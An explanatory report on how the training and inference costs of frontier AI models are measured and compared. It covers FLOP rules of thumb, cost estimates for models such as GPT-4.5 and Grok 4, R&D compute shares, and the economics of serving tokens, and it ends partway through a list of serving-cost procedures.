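# The ratio of training cost to inference cost for frontier AI models: how it is measured and what it shows

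## What is being compared

Training and inference are the two kinds of computation behind an AI model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Inference uses those weights, now fixed, to produce an answer each time somebody enters a question. The developer pays for training once per model, before release, and the amount does not depend on how many people later use it. Each answer costs a little more to produce, so the total inference cost grows with use.

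People who compare training cost with inference cost for frontier models, the most capable of the day, use "the ratio" to mean at least four different quantities. For a single model, these can differ by a factor of a hundred million. Investors want to know whether income from use can repay what a company spends on development. Economists and safety researchers ask how many AI workers could appear at once, since the chips that trained a model can run copies of it as soon as training ends. The comparison also matters for security. Anyone who obtains the weights, by theft or by a legal download, can run the model without having paid for its training, so the gap between the two costs gives some indication of what the weights are worth to them.

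### Counting the arithmetic

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able" (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learned in training. Nearly all of them are weights, and most writers use the two words interchangeably. The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

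*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced two rules of thumb that connect these quantities. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Engineers call this calculation a forward pass because it runs through the model's layers from first to last. Inference consists only of forward passes.

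Training needs the forward pass too, because the model must first make a prediction before anyone can measure how wrong it was. A backward pass follows, from the last layer to the first, and in each layer it has to produce two results. One is how the error would change if the layer's weights changed, which tells the training program how to adjust them. The other is how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the calculation for the preceding layer requires. Each takes about as much work as the forward pass, as both *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, and Meta's *CWM* (2025) explain in their appendices. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP per parameter to the 2 of the forward pass, and a token costs three times as much in training as in inference:

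Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

These rules are still in use. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models improve with scale, uses the factor of 6 to estimate compute. The European Commission (2025) offers the training formula to companies that must work out whether their models cross the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, and accepts any estimate with an error of up to 30%.

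The simple rules leave out the work of comparing each token with the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text, or context. Kaplan and colleagues give a fuller formula for a forward pass, 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width, where N is the number of parameters and width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. In a standard design N is about 12 × layers × width², so the second term adds a fraction of context length / (12 × width) to the first. For a model 8,192 wide, a context of 8,000 tokens adds 8%, while one of about 98,000 tokens doubles the computation. (The Commission's guidelines misstate the condition for ignoring the second term. A footnote compares a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width, a test that any large language model passes.) The omission has mattered little in training so far. *Training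 Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the simple rule with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. Inference on long documents could depart from the rule by much more.

It is also easy to use the wrong parameter count. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, and only the parameters in that part count in the calculation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give an answer 33 times too large.

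### Four ratios from one invented model

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on 12 trillion tokens. The training rule gives 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is modest by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some seventy times as much.

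Turning FLOP into money takes three more numbers, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine as follows:

Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An Nvidia H100, for years the standard AI chip, peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format, and Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training between 20% and 60%. At 40%, the invented run needs 5 million chip-hours. It costs $10 million at $2 per chip-hour, which *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes as close to the median on-demand price in 2026 for the type of chip it used. A cluster of 2,000 chips would finish the run in 104 days, within the two to four months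 that Erben and colleagues give as usual for leading models.

Inference on a million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the same utilisation, one chip does that in 500 seconds, at a serving cost of 28 cents. Serving cost is what the provider spends to process the tokens, not the price it charges customers.

The million-token ratio is the cost of the final training run divided by the cost of using the model for a million tokens. If the run cost $10 million and a million tokens cost 28 cents, the ratio is about 36 million. The final training run is the one that produced the released model, so the ratio excludes earlier experiments and failed runs. When both costs are counted in arithmetic operations instead of dollars, the number of parameters cancels, and the ratio is three times the number of training tokens in millions. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, would have the same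 ratio. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is 99 million. The million-token ratio is the comparison that matters most to someone with copied weights, who gets the product of the entire run and pays only for the tokens.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), writing for Epoch AI, offered an older shortcut: the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute, though with a lot of variation. For the invented model, the square root is 2.7 × 10¹², about 13 times the 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP that one token takes. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shortcut's estimate is about 32 times too high. The two rules of thumb agree with the shortcut exactly only when a model has more parameters than training tokens. The invented model has 120 training tokens per parameter and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than 600 per active parameter, so the shortcut is a poor guide to such models.

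If customers run 200 billion tokens a day through the model for 540 days before the company retires it, they use 108 trillion tokens, which cost $30 million to serve. The lifetime ratio compares the cost of the final training run with the cost of all the inference the model ever does, and here it is one to three. Because a training token costs three times as much as an inference token, the two costs are equal once customers have used three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. In this example that is 36 trillion tokens, or six months of use. Villalobos and Atkinson wrote that lifetime inference often greatly exceeds training, and it clearly can. But the lifetime ratio depends on demand as much as on engineering, so an unpopular model with the same weights could have a ratio of a hundred to one. Until the company retires the model, the ratio is also partly a forecast.

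A company's accounts show neither of these figures, but they may provide enough to calculate an annual spending ratio, which is R&D compute spending in a year divided by inference spending in the same year. R&D compute includes all computation used to develop models, including small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If the same share holds for the invented company, its $10 million run is part of $100 million in R&D compute spending. A year of inference, at 200 billion tokens a day, costs it $20 million. Its annual spending ratio is therefore five to one, even though the model itself will consume three times as much in inference as its final run did. Epoch AI uses press reports to derive figures for Anthropic in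 2025 of $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, a ratio of about 1.5.

Whether computation falls on the training or inference side of the ratio depends on its purpose, because both can involve the same operations. When a company has a model write a hundred practice solutions and trains on the best ten, writing them takes only forward passes, just as serving a customer does, but it is part of development. The European Commission counts the compute used for all hundred towards the training compute of the most powerful models, provided the data stay private. It lets companies leave out exploratory research and failed experiments that produced only knowledge for the staff. The legal figure for a model can therefore be higher than a narrow count of its final run but still well below the R&D compute behind it.

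The last of the four quantities, the copy count, is the number of instances of the model that the training chips can run side by side. When the training run ends, the company has 2,000 chips that together deliver 8 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the cluster can process 4 million tokens a second. If one instance works at 40 tokens a second, or around 30 words, the copy count is 100,000. The count means little without the speed, because at 80 tokens a second it would be 50,000. For companies with several kinds of chip, analysts first convert the stock into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) does this by comparing peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

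The calculations above assume that chip utilisation is the same in inference as in training. Denain and Wu assume it is lower in inference, so the table also shows the results if inference utilisation is 10% while training stays at 40%.

| Quantity | What is divided by what | Serving at 40% utilisation | Serving at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-token ratio | Final training run / cost of a million tokens | 36 million | 9 million |
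| Lifetime ratio | Final training run / all inference by that model | 1 to 3 | 1 to 12 |
| Annual spending ratio | Year's R&D compute / year's inference | 5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Copy count | Computing speed of the training chips / speed one copy needs | 100,000 | 25,000 |

Changing one assumption by a factor of four can shift a company's estimated spending from mostly R&D to an almost even split, but the four quantities still differ.

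### Three meanings of cost

The $10 million above is what a customer would pay to rent the chips from a cloud company. A developer that owns its chips has different costs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) compared ways of estimating training cost for models released up to the end of 2023. Their preferred method depreciates the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking equipment as better hardware becomes available, then adds the depreciation during the training run to the cost of electricity. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average.

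In Cottier and colleagues' model, hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. Suppose the invented company paid $40,000 per chip, including its share of servers and networking, a year before the run began. Each chip is worth about $29,000 at the start and loses about 9% of that over the 104 days, which comes to $5.3 million across the cluster. If each chip draws 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run uses $500,000 of electricity. Energy is then about 9% of the combined hardware and energy cost, in line with the average they found.

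The write-off, which is the share of the chips' price that a training run uses up, is easy to confuse with the outlay, which is the full price. The 2,000 chips cost $80 million to buy, fifteen times the write-off for the run. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire and the final run cost $40 million. A would-be competitor needs to raise enough capital to cover the outlay, but counting all of it as the cost of one model overstates that cost, because the chips can be used for years afterward.

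The appropriate meaning of "cost" depends on who is paying. Cottier and colleagues recommend the write-off method for frontier models because, they say, developers mostly own their hardware or rent it privately for less than the public price. Epoch AI has since reported that, as of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. For those two, the most accurate figure is a negotiated rental rate, which probably lies between the write-off and the public price. The write-off method fits Google better, since it designs its own chips and owns a great many. Someone who steals a model's weights and has no data centre would pay the rental price. For an owner deciding whether to run one more job on idle chips, the right measure is the cost of electricity alone.

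Training and inference costs must be measured on the same basis. Measuring training at the rental price and inference at the cost of electricity would give the hypothetical model a million-token ratio of 720 million, twenty times the figure when both use the same basis.

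## Estimating the cost of a training run

Few AI companies publish what a training run cost them, so most of the figures in circulation are outsiders' reconstructions. Nearly all of these come from one of two procedures. The chip-hour method starts from the hardware:

1. Estimate how many chips the developer used.
2. Multiply by the length of the run in hours, which gives chip-hours.
3. Multiply by the price of a chip-hour.

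The FLOP method starts from the model:

1. Estimate the total FLOP, usually as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
2. Divide by the chip's peak speed, its utilisation and 3,600 to get chip-hours.
3. Multiply by the price of a chip-hour.

Both methods estimate chip-hours, and the choice between them depends on the available evidence. The chip-hour method needs no utilisation figure, because a developer pays as much for an idle chip as for a working one. It also works when nobody outside the company knows the model's size. It is the better choice when executives have talked about their cluster or satellite photographs show the building that houses it. The FLOP method suits models whose developers have published parameter and training token counts, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B.

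That model used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, this comes to 27 million chip-hours, or $53 million at $2 per chip-hour. The cost would be $107 million at 20% utilisation and $36 million at 60%. Nana Bianca's *Charted*, which reposts a chart of training costs, puts the same run at $170 million. That implies a price of more than $6 per chip-hour at 40% utilisation. It is hard to compare cost estimates without knowing the price and utilisation they assume.

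A rental price already covers electricity and the network between the chips, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, point out, so adding a power bill would count it twice. For a developer that owns its chips, the price of a chip-hour is the value that the chip loses in that hour, plus electricity. The full paper by Cottier and colleagues approximates the loss as follows:

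Write-off per chip-hour ≈ value of the chip at the start of the run × 0.32 / 8,760

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous rate that produces an annual loss of 28%. "Value" includes a share of the surrounding equipment. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a bare chip by 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network, which together double it. They leave out the data centre building, its staff and loan interest. A chip worth $29,000 on this basis loses $1.07 an hour.

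### When the inputs are missing

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came out without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Analysts can still narrow their estimates. Epoch AI tracks the largest known data centre over time. Its capacity was equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, which limits the computing power that a run at a single site could have used. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would get more for the same money.

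If neither the hardware nor the model's size is known, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the unknown model's compute from its score. It then takes the median of the estimates across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. The method also fails for reasoning models, which raise their scores by doing more computation at inference. A dollar figure based on such an estimate includes this error as well as the uncertainty about utilisation and price.

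Some FLOP estimates started out as dollar figures. Epoch calculated the compute for Mistral Large from a known training cost and a cloud company's price list. It did something similar for Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Anthropic had put the cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. Converting these estimates back into dollars gives only the original figure, distorted by the price and utilisation the second analyst assumes.

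### GPT-4.5, worked both ways

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and has not said what it cost to train. Epoch AI used the chip-hour method because it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. It based its range for the number of chips on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. It based its range for the duration on a run that probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Prices at the time were around $2 per H100-hour.

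| | Low | Geometric middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The geometric middle is the square root of the low estimate times the high estimate. It suits this calculation because the inputs are multiplied together and an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it. The ordinary average of the two extreme costs, about $660 million, would give far too much weight to the top of the range.

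The lowest and highest cost estimates are much less likely than the individual inputs that produce them. Epoch set each low input at the 10th percentile, meaning that it saw a one-in-ten chance of a lower value, and each high input at the 90th. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them fall at or below their low values is one in a thousand. If each input is also log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the 80% range for the cost is roughly $205 million to $750 million.

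Data-centre size and training time also give reason to doubt the top figure. Epoch's record of the largest data centres lists none above 80,000 H100-equivalents before September 2024, when the run was probably ending. Epoch's dates for the run, May to September, allow 153 days at most. At those limits and the top price of $3 per H100-hour, the run would have cost about $880 million. OpenAI could have exceeded that only by spreading the run over several sites or by training for longer than Epoch thinks.

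The FLOP method gives a much lower estimate. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure Epoch inferred from benchmark scores. At 40% utilisation that is 45 million chip-hours, which would cost $95 million at the same middle price. At the same utilisation, the 185 million chip-hours in the table would give 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times Epoch's figure. That gap is within the error that the benchmark method showed in testing, so the hardware estimate deserves more weight. The hardware estimate is also uncertain, because satellite images can show how many chips a site might hold but not whether all of them were used to train one model for the whole period.

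### Published costs since 2016

Cottier and colleagues supply the longest consistent series. It covers models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For the 41 models with enough data, the hardware write-off plus electricity for the final run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices were twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times per year. Either basis therefore works for measuring the trend, but the choice matters a great deal when estimating the cost of a particular model.

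Whether an estimate uses rental prices matters most for Google. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the final training run for Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost $30 million, while the chart reposted by Nana Bianca gives $192 million. For GPT-4, the two figures are $40 million and $79 million. The chart's numbers appear to be based on rental prices, which include a cloud company's profit that Google does not pay on chips it designs itself. Nobody outside Google knows what those chips cost to make. For the version released in 2021, Cottier and colleagues estimated $2,200 per chip from manufacturing costs and $12,100 from the price of comparable Nvidia chips, then used the geometric mean, about $5,200. The true cost of Gemini's hardware could therefore be well above or below their figure, though even the higher chip price would not close the gap with the rental estimate.

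The training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the most expensive for which there is a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had disclosed about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much the company had scaled up since. At rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, the median cost is $490 million. Epoch also estimated the cost to a company that owned the chips, using their purchase price, the time over which they lose their value, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. This estimate was also $490 million, including about $40 million for electricity.

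| Model | Released | Write-off plus electricity | At rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | $30 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | – | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | 2024 | – | $107 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | – | $390 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | $490 million |

The agreement for Grok 4 suggests that the twofold gap between renting and owning can vary. It depends on rental prices, which follow supply and demand, and on how fast the analyst assumes chips lose value. Epoch's ownership figure implies a write-off of around $1.80 per chip-hour, well above the $1.07 in the earlier example. The number of chip-hours is a larger source of uncertainty. Epoch's separate estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the same model is consistent with 246 million chip-hours only if utilisation was 57%, near the top of the usual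 range. At 40% utilisation, the FLOP method would give a cost of $700 million.

Most leading models of 2025 seem to have cost less to train than Grok 4. In a note reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the academic Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch guesses that the larger Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. On H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per hour, that would cost $70 million to $280 million. Under the same assumptions, the main training run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, would cost $14 million, excluding any later training.

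Little information is available on the American companies' largest models of 2026. As of July, Grok 4 was still the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's database to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that the record has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. Growth of 2.4 times per year would have raised it eighteenfold. Cottier and colleagues had extended their trend to a run of $1 billion by the start of 2027, and they quoted a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers would spend close to that on a single run in 2024. The highest estimate in July 2026 was about $500 million. The published data don't show whether growth in spending on single runs has slowed or companies have stopped disclosing enough for anyone to see it.

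### What the final run leaves out

All these figures are for final training runs. Cottier and colleagues tried to include earlier development work for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Based on what was known about a few models, they assumed that development took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, including the run itself. For GPT-4, this raised the hardware write-off to $90 million. They also added research staff pay, including shares, which made up 29% to 49% of the total across the four models. If hardware was 47% to 64% of the total, as they found, developing GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million, around four times the cost of its final run.

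By 2024 the final run had become a much smaller share of the total, at least at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and that the final training runs for its released models accounted for 9.6% of this, or about $480 million. To allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it, Epoch counted models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

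GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million, so the final runs' share of the total depends heavily on the estimate above. But even if that one run had cost $1.2 billion, final runs would still have been only about a quarter of the total. The $5 billion is also uncertain. It comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of that year, and part of it rests on Epoch's guess that OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over two years. If the period was four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share of final runs 7%.

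The multipliers of ten for OpenAI and up to four from Cottier and colleagues measure somewhat different things. Cottier and colleagues counted only the work that led to a particular model. OpenAI's R&D compute also includes basic research and models the company never released, and some of the work will have benefited later models.

Denain and Wu made the same estimate for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The totals come from prospectuses, which are more reliable than press reports about OpenAI, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs using the FLOP method. They assumed prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and, for most training, a utilisation of 15% to 35%. This utilisation is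 lower than usual because they assumed the chip was the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

Several weak points affect the two shares:

- MiniMax's share depends on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share is 12.2%. That figure is too low, since the R&D spending it is divided by still includes the work on Hailuo.
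- Z.ai's spending figure covers computing services bought from other companies, but not the use of its own equipment. Its true share is therefore probably somewhat lower than 12.3%.
- For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, the article gives a utilisation of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Moving from one to the other changes the cost of that part of training by a factor of about three.

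These are also shares of spending, and shares of FLOP would be different. Experiments fail, get held up by other experiments and leave chips idle, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu also argue that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn this from its rivals should be able to build a similar model for a fraction of the cost, and should spend a larger share of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai, which is also behind the leading companies, spends a similar share on final runs to OpenAI. Three companies are too few to draw a firmer conclusion.

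The growth of data centres has left plenty of computing capacity for experiments. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's per month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A run the size of Grok 4's would occupy the site for about a month, leaving the rest of the year for other work.

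The most common error in reports on training costs is to report the cost of the final run as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost, for example, covers only a final run. Comparing the cost of one company's final run with another's annual R&D budget can make the first company look ten times as efficient even when both spend their money in the same way.

### Why a newer model can cost less

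Each numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. That would require 700 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, which would cost $1.4 billion at $2 per chip-hour. To finish in five months, OpenAI would have needed about 195,000 chips, almost as many as the largest known data centre had in early 2025.

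Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. It attributes this to higher returns from post-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the reasoning models that appeared around September 2024, tripling the small amount of post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling the far larger amount used for pre-training.

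In Epoch's round-number example, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the benchmark. The $200 million is also a loose figure. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4's $500 million, which agrees better with the $390 million above.

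Epoch thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, which would have produced an even better model, because it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and someone has to design the tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and considered this a disaster. A smaller model could go through more rounds of post-training before the release date. It would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered. This explanation is inferred from outside OpenAI and fits the known facts, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

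Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch estimates from press reports of OpenAI's projections that the company's spending on R&D compute rose by 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Judging OpenAI's spending by its flagship models' final runs would have wrongly shown a fall. GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, because once post-training is as large as pre-training, tripling post-training again would double the cost of the entire run.

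The shift towards post-training also makes it easier to count the cost of one base model several times by mistake. A base model is the product of pre-training, and a company can post-train it repeatedly and sell each result under a new name. For OpenAI's reasoning models from o1-preview to the first version of o3, Epoch assumed that they were built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and added only 1% to 30% of the base models' compute. Counting a full pre-training run for each of them would multiply the total several times over. Outsiders often cannot tell when a base model is new. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests only as a guess that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.0 share a base model.

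When several releases share a base model, how to count the cost of training it depends on the question. A company's annual accounts should include it once, in the year of the run. An estimate of the cost of building Opus 4.8 from scratch should include all of it, even if other models use the same base. A lifetime ratio of training to inference cost should include the base once, plus the post-training of each release, and compare that total with the cost of serving every token from all of those releases.

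## Estimating the cost of serving tokens

The cost of serving a token depends on how many customers use the same chips at the same time. With the same model and server, a million tokens can cost more than $30 when few customers share the chips, or less than 30 cents when many do. A developer can plan a training run to keep its chips busy around the clock, but how busy the serving chips are depends on customer demand.

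### What happens when a model answers

A model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A token takes roughly the same arithmetic in either stage, but decoding requires the chips to fetch the model's weights more often. The weights sit in memory beside the processor and must move into it before any calculation can start. One fetch in prefill can serve the whole prompt, which may be thousands of tokens long, while in decoding the chips fetch the weights again for every token.

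Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from a simple formula for short conversations:

Time per decoding step = the larger of (size of the weights / memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size / FLOP per second)

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Batch size is the number of users whose next tokens the chips compute together. The formula takes the larger of the two times instead of their sum because a chip can compute while it reads from memory.

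The invented model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, reads it at 26.4 terabytes per second and costs $16 an hour at $2 per chip. Fetching the weights takes 7.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.025 milliseconds, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time with a single user. The server still fetches the weights only once per step when it has 300 users, so it produces 300 tokens in the time it would need for one.

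| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0.3% | $33.67 |
| 10 | 132 | 3% | $3.37 |
| 100 | 132 | 33% | $0.34 |
| 303 | 132 | 100% | $0.11 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 100% | $0.11 |

Beyond 303 simultaneous users, the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights, so adding users slows everyone's output without lowering the cost per token. That threshold depends on the chip, not the size of the model. The 40% utilisation in the earlier example corresponds to about 120 simultaneous users, and 10% to about 30. The top row of the table covers running copied weights for a single user, where the million-token ratio is about 300,000 instead of 36 million.

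Real servers gain less from batching than the table suggests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, compared with the factor of six that the formula would predict.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Each token uses only a few of the experts, but the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all of them, so the chips have to fetch almost the entire model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its ratio of fetching to arithmetic is therefore 18 times as high as in a model that uses all its parameters, which raises the threshold from about 300 users to about 5,500. Only a provider with a lot of traffic can fill a batch that size.

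### Why long conversations cost more

Users can share the weights, but each has a separate conversation. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the earlier keys to find which tokens are relevant, then uses their values. Servers store the keys and values in a key-value cache, because recomputing them for every new token would repeat a lot of arithmetic. But the cache takes up memory, and the chips have to read all of it at every step.

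Erdil puts the cache of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, at about 360 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens occupies 36 GB. If the invented model needs the same amount per token, the 440 GB left on its server after loading the weights can hold 122 conversations of 10,000 tokens or 12 of 100,000. Reading the caches as well as the weights raises the cost of a million output tokens to $0.88 in the first case and about $8.90 in the second. With 122 users and no caches to read, the cost would be $0.28.

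A larger batch can't remove the cost of reading the cache, since each extra user adds another cache to read. For Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens, Erdil calculates that reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Designers can reduce this cost by shrinking the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes long conversations around six times cheaper when the provider serves them slowly, but its chips must do more arithmetic at each step.

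Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, they could generate 20 billion output tokens a second. Making the prompts sixteen times as long, at 128,000 tokens, would cut output by a factor of forty, to 500 million tokens a second.

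The same article describes two techniques providers use to get more output from their chips. A server can process one customer's prompt while generating another's answer, because prefill can use the processors that decoding leaves idle. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so it doesn't have to fetch its weights for each token. Epoch AI estimates that speculative decoding raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The gain disappears once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, because checking wrong guesses also takes arithmetic.

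Generating tokens faster also raises the cost per token. Spreading a model over more chips makes each step faster, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging results. In Erdil's model, raising the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 83 tokens per second for each user increases the cost from $0.52 to $0.70 per million tokens. A cost per token is therefore hard to interpret without the speed and context length it assumes. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* argues that a provider can arrive at practically any price per token for the same model by changing a few such settings.

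### Three procedures

Outsiders can estimate serving cost in three ways:

1. Take the list price as a rough ceiling.
2. Multiply the price by one minus the gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.
3. Divide the price of the chips per hour by the number of tokens they produce in an hour.

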